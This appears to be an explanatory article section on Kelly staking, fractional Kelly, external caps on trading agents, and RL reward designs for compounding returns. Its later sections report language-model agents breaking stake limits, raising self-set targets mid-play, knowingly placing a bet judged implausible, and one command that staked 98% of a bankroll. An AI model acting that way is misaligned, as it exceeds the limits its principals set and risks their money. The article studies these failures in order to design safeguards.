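A growth maximiser risks a limited share of its balance, but no balance is large enough to make it stop betting. Doubling the balance adds the same amount to its logarithm at 100 units as at 100 million, so the agent stakes 25 units on the coin in the first case and 25 million in the second. In the casino discussion, a commenter noticed that a Bob who follows the Kelly formula stays at the table for ever, as does the Bob who bets everything, though the Kelly Bob keeps some money.

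The limit on the stake also rises when the odds improve. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time instead of 50%, the Kelly fraction would go from 25% to 70%. The formula sets no limit on a bet that can't lose.

More caution about risk doesn't solve this. For the principal who maximises −1/balance, going from 100 to 200 units is worth more than going from 200 to any larger sum. Yet an agent that acts on this preference still stakes 12.5% of its balance on every toss, however large that balance is, because each favourable bet adds a little value and playing takes none away. It would eventually stop if each round also subtracted a small fixed amount of value, since the possible gain would become too small to make up for it. An agent that maximises the logarithm would keep playing if that amount were less than the growth rate, so its principal would have to set a maximum balance or a date on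 which to stop.

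## Setting the stake and training an agent to set it

A principal who wants growth can use the Kelly formula to set the stake, but the formula requires the true odds, and an agent has only an estimate of them. Gamblers and investors usually respond by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake, which they call fractional Kelly. The principal must also decide who or what keeps the agent to that stake.

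### Half the Kelly stake

If an agent stakes c times the Kelly fraction, the earlier approximation for moderate swings (expected gain minus volatility drag, or f m − f² s²/2) becomes

growth rate ≈ (2c − c²) × highest possible growth rate

Betting half the Kelly stake therefore keeps three quarters of the growth and halves the swings, which are proportional to the stake. For the 50%/40% coin, the exact growth rates are 0.47% a round at a stake of 12.5% and 0.62% at the full 25%.

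| Stake, relative to Kelly | Share of the highest growth | Size of swings, relative to Kelly | Chance of ever falling to half the starting balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 44% | ¼ | 1% |
| ½ | 75% | ½ | 12.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 1½ | 75% | 1½ | 79% |
| 2 | 0% | 2 | 100% |

(The last column assumes small, frequent bets that continue for ever at correctly estimated odds.)

Staking 1.5 times the Kelly fraction gives the same growth as staking half the Kelly fraction, but with swings three times as large. An agent that is unsure of the Kelly fraction should therefore stake less than its best estimate.

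A principal can also base the stake on the loss they are willing to risk. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) treats fractional Kelly as an ad hoc method and instead maximises growth subject to a limit, such as a chance of less than 10% that the balance ever falls 30% below its starting level. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so the paper uses a bound on the probability. For the simple bets in the table, this chance is 70% at the full Kelly stake, 34% at half and 8% at a quarter, so a quarter would satisfy the limit.

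### An overestimated edge

The case for a smaller stake is much stronger when the estimated odds may be wrong. On an even-money bet, which doubles the stake or loses it, the Kelly fraction is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. An agent that believes it wins 60% of the time will stake 20% of its balance. If it really wins 55% of the time, its growth rate is

0.55 ln 1.2 + 0.45 ln 0.8 = −0.0001

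or about zero. The agent has a real edge and gains nothing from it. Half of its intended stake is 10%, which happens to be exactly the Kelly fraction for the true odds.

| True chance of winning | Highest possible growth, per bet | Growth at a 20% stake | Growth at a 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 52% | 0.1% | −1.2% | −0.1% |
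| 50% | 0% | −2.0% | −0.5% |

An error of five percentage points is easy to make, since that is the standard error of a winning rate measured over 100 bets.

Where a market quotes its own odds, fractional Kelly has another interpretation. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount on a blended probability:

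λ × own estimate + (1 − λ) × market's estimate

Half Kelly on a 60% estimate against a market price of 50% is thus the same stake as full Kelly on a 55% estimate. The formula also explains why a quarter of the Kelly stake did not protect Claude Opus 4.6 when it bet on Burnley. The model's estimate was 40.1% and the odds implied 12.5% before removing the bookmaker's margin, so the quarter stake was right only if Burnley's chance was about 19%.

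The right fraction depends on how good the estimates are. Suppose an agent's true edges vary around zero and its estimates of them contain independent errors. The best guess of an edge is then the raw estimate multiplied by

variance of true edges / (variance of true edges + variance of errors)

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) points out that this is also the fraction of the Kelly stake that maximises growth. The fraction is one half when the errors are typically as large as the edges, one fifth when they are twice as large, and four fifths when they are half as large. This reduction applies to raw estimates. An agent that has already moved its forecast towards the market and then halves its stake is correcting twice, which is safe but gives up growth.

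*Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) calls the fractional approach a simple heuristic that is very efficient in practice. But it can't make a bet with no edge profitable. In an example from *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020), halving the stakes corrects a trader's overbetting on a profitable opportunity but still leaves money staked on a losing one.

### Where to put the limit

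The easiest arrangement is to tell the agent its limit and rely on its judgement, but an agent can judge well which bets deserve more money and still fail to add up its stakes correctly. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested something close to this arrangement. Three language models forecast whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly, and backed each forecast with play money from a balance of a million coins. The total staked in a round could not exceed the balance. In three of nine runs, the model broke that rule by about 0.2%, although it tracked its wins and losses correctly. The models' forecasts were right 99% of the time when they staked 40,000 coins or more, and 74% of the time when they staked 1,000 or fewer.

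A larger failure is to recognize that a bet is wrong and make it anyway. Grady and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that its apparent edge on a Burnley match was implausible given the squad, but still followed its statistical model because that was its chosen method. In other runs, agents had correct staking code but did not use it.

Limits that an agent sets for itself are even weaker. In a second experiment by Lee and colleagues, six models chose each round between leaving with their money and taking one of three gambles, each of which lost money on average. When the prompt asked the model to set its own target, bankruptcies rose from about 19% of games to about 36%. The model also raised its target during play in nearly half of those games, compared with 11–17% without that instruction.

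Changing the training objective could improve the agent's choices in situations that no written rule covers. A reward based on real results also penalises overconfident stakes, so the agent could learn to stake less than its own estimates suggest. But the principal can't be sure that the agent will keep doing this in a market unlike the training environment.

A cap enforced outside the model doesn't depend on either. In the design that Xia and colleagues describe for trading agents, a separate execution module turns the model's decisions into orders under risk constraints. This module is a natural place for the cap, since it can read the actual balance and reject any order above the limit. With a 5% cap, the malformed command that staked 98% of Kimi K2.5's remaining bankroll would have put at most 5% at risk.

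The details of the cap matter:

- The cap should be a share of the current balance, because a fixed sum becomes a larger share after losses.
- It should cover all positions that can lose together. If five agents each stake 10% of a shared account on the same toss of the coin, the account has 50% at stake and stops growing.
- It needs a companion limit on total losses. On the slot machine that Lee and colleagues used, an agent that staked 5% of its balance every round would typically lose about half of its money in 100 rounds.

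The cap also slows growth whenever the agent correctly identifies an unusually good bet. A principal can limit this loss by setting the cap at the Kelly fraction for the largest edge they find believable and letting the agent choose smaller stakes. For the even-money bet, a principal who doubts that any agent wins more than 55% of the time would set the cap at 10%.

### What training on expected return teaches

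Reinforcement learning usually gives an agent a reward at each step and adjusts the agent to raise the expected total. If the reward is the change in the balance, the total is the final balance minus the starting one. Staking everything on the coin maximises the expected final balance after any number of tosses, so an agent that learned to do this would have learned its task correctly.

Baumann and colleagues trained agents on the coin toss with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that makes successful actions more likely while limiting the size of each policy update. The agent started with 100 units and chose its stake before each toss. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses. They repeated the experiment with two other rewards, the change in the logarithm of the balance and the change in a transformation estimated from a recorded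 run.

| Reward in training | Median final balance | Mean final balance | Growth per round in the median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the balance | 0.00025 | 115 | −1.3% |
| Change in the logarithm | 5,645 | 15,883 | +0.40% |
| Change in the learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 | +0.52% |

The first agent lost almost everything in a typical run, although Baumann and colleagues note in their 2026 review that its policy was less extreme than going all in.

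The first agent also had the lowest mean, even though it was trained to maximise the mean, because 100 runs were too few to include the rare large wins. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,000, above the 15,883 of the agent trained on logarithms. A principal who compared the agents only by their means could therefore get the opposite ranking from a longer test.

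The logarithm didn't produce the Kelly stake exactly either. A constant stake of 25% would give a median of about 50,000 units. The second agent's median and mean are close to what a constant stake of 10% would produce, so it was probably too cautious. Results varied between training runs, and some agents trained on transformed rewards got stuck staking nothing. The learned transformation's lead over the logarithm is therefore weak evidence that it is the better transformation.

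Average-reward training, which maximises the reward per step over an unlimited period, still leads the agent to stake everything, because it takes the expected value before it lets time go to infinity. Over 100 tosses from a balance of 100, staking everything has an expected gain of about 130 units per toss, compared with about 2.5 for the Kelly stake. Giving later rewards less weight, another standard practice, doesn't help either, because a larger stake raises both the expected gain this round and the expected balance for the next.

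### Learned transformations

The first remedy changes the reward but keeps the training method. The trainer uses the procedure described earlier to estimate an ergodicity transformation from a recorded run, then rewards the agent for changes in the transformed total.

A transformation that makes the agent cautious is not enough if it has the wrong shape. Baumann and colleagues also tried the exponential transformation common in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, and with the risk-averse version the agent always learned to stake nothing. The exponential transformation suits totals that grow ever more slowly, but the balance in the coin game grows or shrinks exponentially.

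Baumann and colleagues also tested learned transformations on two standard control tasks, using REINFORCE, which updates the agent only after an episode ends. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. When they doubled the lengths of the pole and the episode after training, the agent with transformed rewards did slightly better than the ordinary one. In reacher, a jointed arm has to follow a target. When they lengthened one of the arm's links by half, only the agent with transformed rewards still succeeded. These results are averages over five runs. They are evidence that the transformation makes agents more robust to changed conditions, but they provide little evidence about compounding, because neither task's rewards are proportional to what the agent has already earned.

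The limits described earlier also apply when the method is used in training. In a business, for example, the right transformation might depend on the season or on how much inventory the agent holds, as well as on the accumulated total.

### A geometric-mean term

Sheng and Baumann add growth to the usual objective instead of replacing the reward:

(1 − λ) × expected total reward + λ × long-run growth rate

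The weight λ ranges from 0, which is ordinary training, to 1. Since the long-run growth rate is unknown, the method estimates it from a sliding window of N consecutive rewards. It adds them up, takes the Nth root of the sum's absolute value, and restores the sum's sign.

They tested the method on cart-pole, with a window of five steps, and on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with a window of two. For most values of λ, the median score over 100 episodes was higher than with ordinary training, and they report that the mean improved too. With λ at 1, the method also learned a winning strategy for the coin.

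However, the estimate is only loosely related to a growth rate. With a window of two, a guaranteed gain of 50 scores √50, or 7.1, while an even chance of gaining 100 or nothing scores 5 on average, so the agent prefers the guaranteed gain. But a guaranteed loss of 50 scores −7.1, while an even chance of losing 100 or nothing scores −5 on average, so the agent prefers to gamble, which is a bad policy when its balance has just fallen. The method also requires a fixed list of possible actions, such as a menu of stakes, and the trainer has to tune both λ and N.

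### Training over repeated rounds

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) make the agent face the same choice several times within a training episode, carrying its balance from one round to the next. They leave the reward and the objective unchanged.

In the first experiment, a safe action multiplies the balance by 1.2, while a risky one either doubles or halves it. An agent that maximises the expected balance should switch to the safe action once the chance of halving exceeds 53%, while one that maximises growth should switch at 37%. Agents trained on single decisions switched near 53%, even though they used a neural network to estimate the value of each action. With repeated decisions, the switch moved towards 37%.

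In the second experiment, the agent chose what share of its balance to put into an investment that either tripled or lost 80%. When both outcomes are equally likely, the Kelly fraction is 37.5%, but investing 100% gives the highest expected balance. Verbruggen and colleagues trained 20 agents for each episode length of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. With one round, the agents' investing was nearly all-or-nothing, and more rounds brought it close to the Kelly fraction. A single agent that had to learn the right share for every probability of winning needed longer training and was harder to stabilise.

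Even with this remedy, investing everything maximizes the expected reward, whatever the number of rounds, because the reward in the second experiment is still the final balance minus the initial one. Repetition works because the agent rarely sees the outcomes that make all-in investing look good. With 20 rounds at even odds, 87% of the expected all-in balance comes from runs with at least 18 wins, and only about one run in 5,000 has that many. Verbruggen and colleagues also attribute the effect to typical outcomes dominating the agent's experience. Much longer training would include more of the lucky runs and might push the agent back towards larger stakes. Rewarding the change in the logarithm of the balance avoids this problem because it changes which stake is optimal.

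### Language-model agents

All of these training experiments used small networks on simple tasks. A language model that trades also has to estimate the odds, write code and remember its rules over hundreds of steps, so the results may not carry over to it.

*KellyBench* contains most of what is needed to test directly whether training an agent on a growth reward improves its stakes. Its reward already measures growth, and it has three seasons for training, with 350 matchdays in total, before the 2023–24 season used for testing. Grady and colleagues compared only existing models, so their results don't answer this question. A trainer would also have to replace the infinite penalty for bankruptcy with a large finite one and guard against memorised match results.

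Lee and colleagues intervened more directly on two open models. They compared each model's internal activity in rounds with unusually bold and unusually cautious bets, then removed the difference while the model was choosing. On average, the share of its balance that each model bet fell by about four percentage points in one model and five in the other. The intervention lowers the stake but sets no upper limit on it, so it can't replace an external cap.

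### The cost of a wrong verdict

A principal may misjudge whether the agent's returns compound, and the two mistakes have different costs. Suppose first that an agent tosses the coin once a day with an account that the principal resets to 100 units every morning, taking any profit and covering any loss. Staking the whole account earns 5 units a day on average. If the principal wrongly imposes the Kelly fraction, the agent earns an average of only 1.25 units a day, which reduces expected profit by 375 units over 100 days.

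If the balance carries over and the principal wrongly leaves the agent free to stake everything, the median balance after 100 tosses is half a unit, compared with 186 units at the Kelly stake. This may be the cheaper mistake for a principal with plenty of other money, since the account can lose no more than its initial 100 units, but the median outcome is close to ruin for a principal who owns nothing else.

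The first mistake is also easier to reverse. An agent under a needless limit can stake its full account the day after the principal lifts the limit. An agent that stakes its full balance on every toss has typically lost 99% of it after about 90 tosses, and would then need about 740 more tosses at the Kelly stake to recover.
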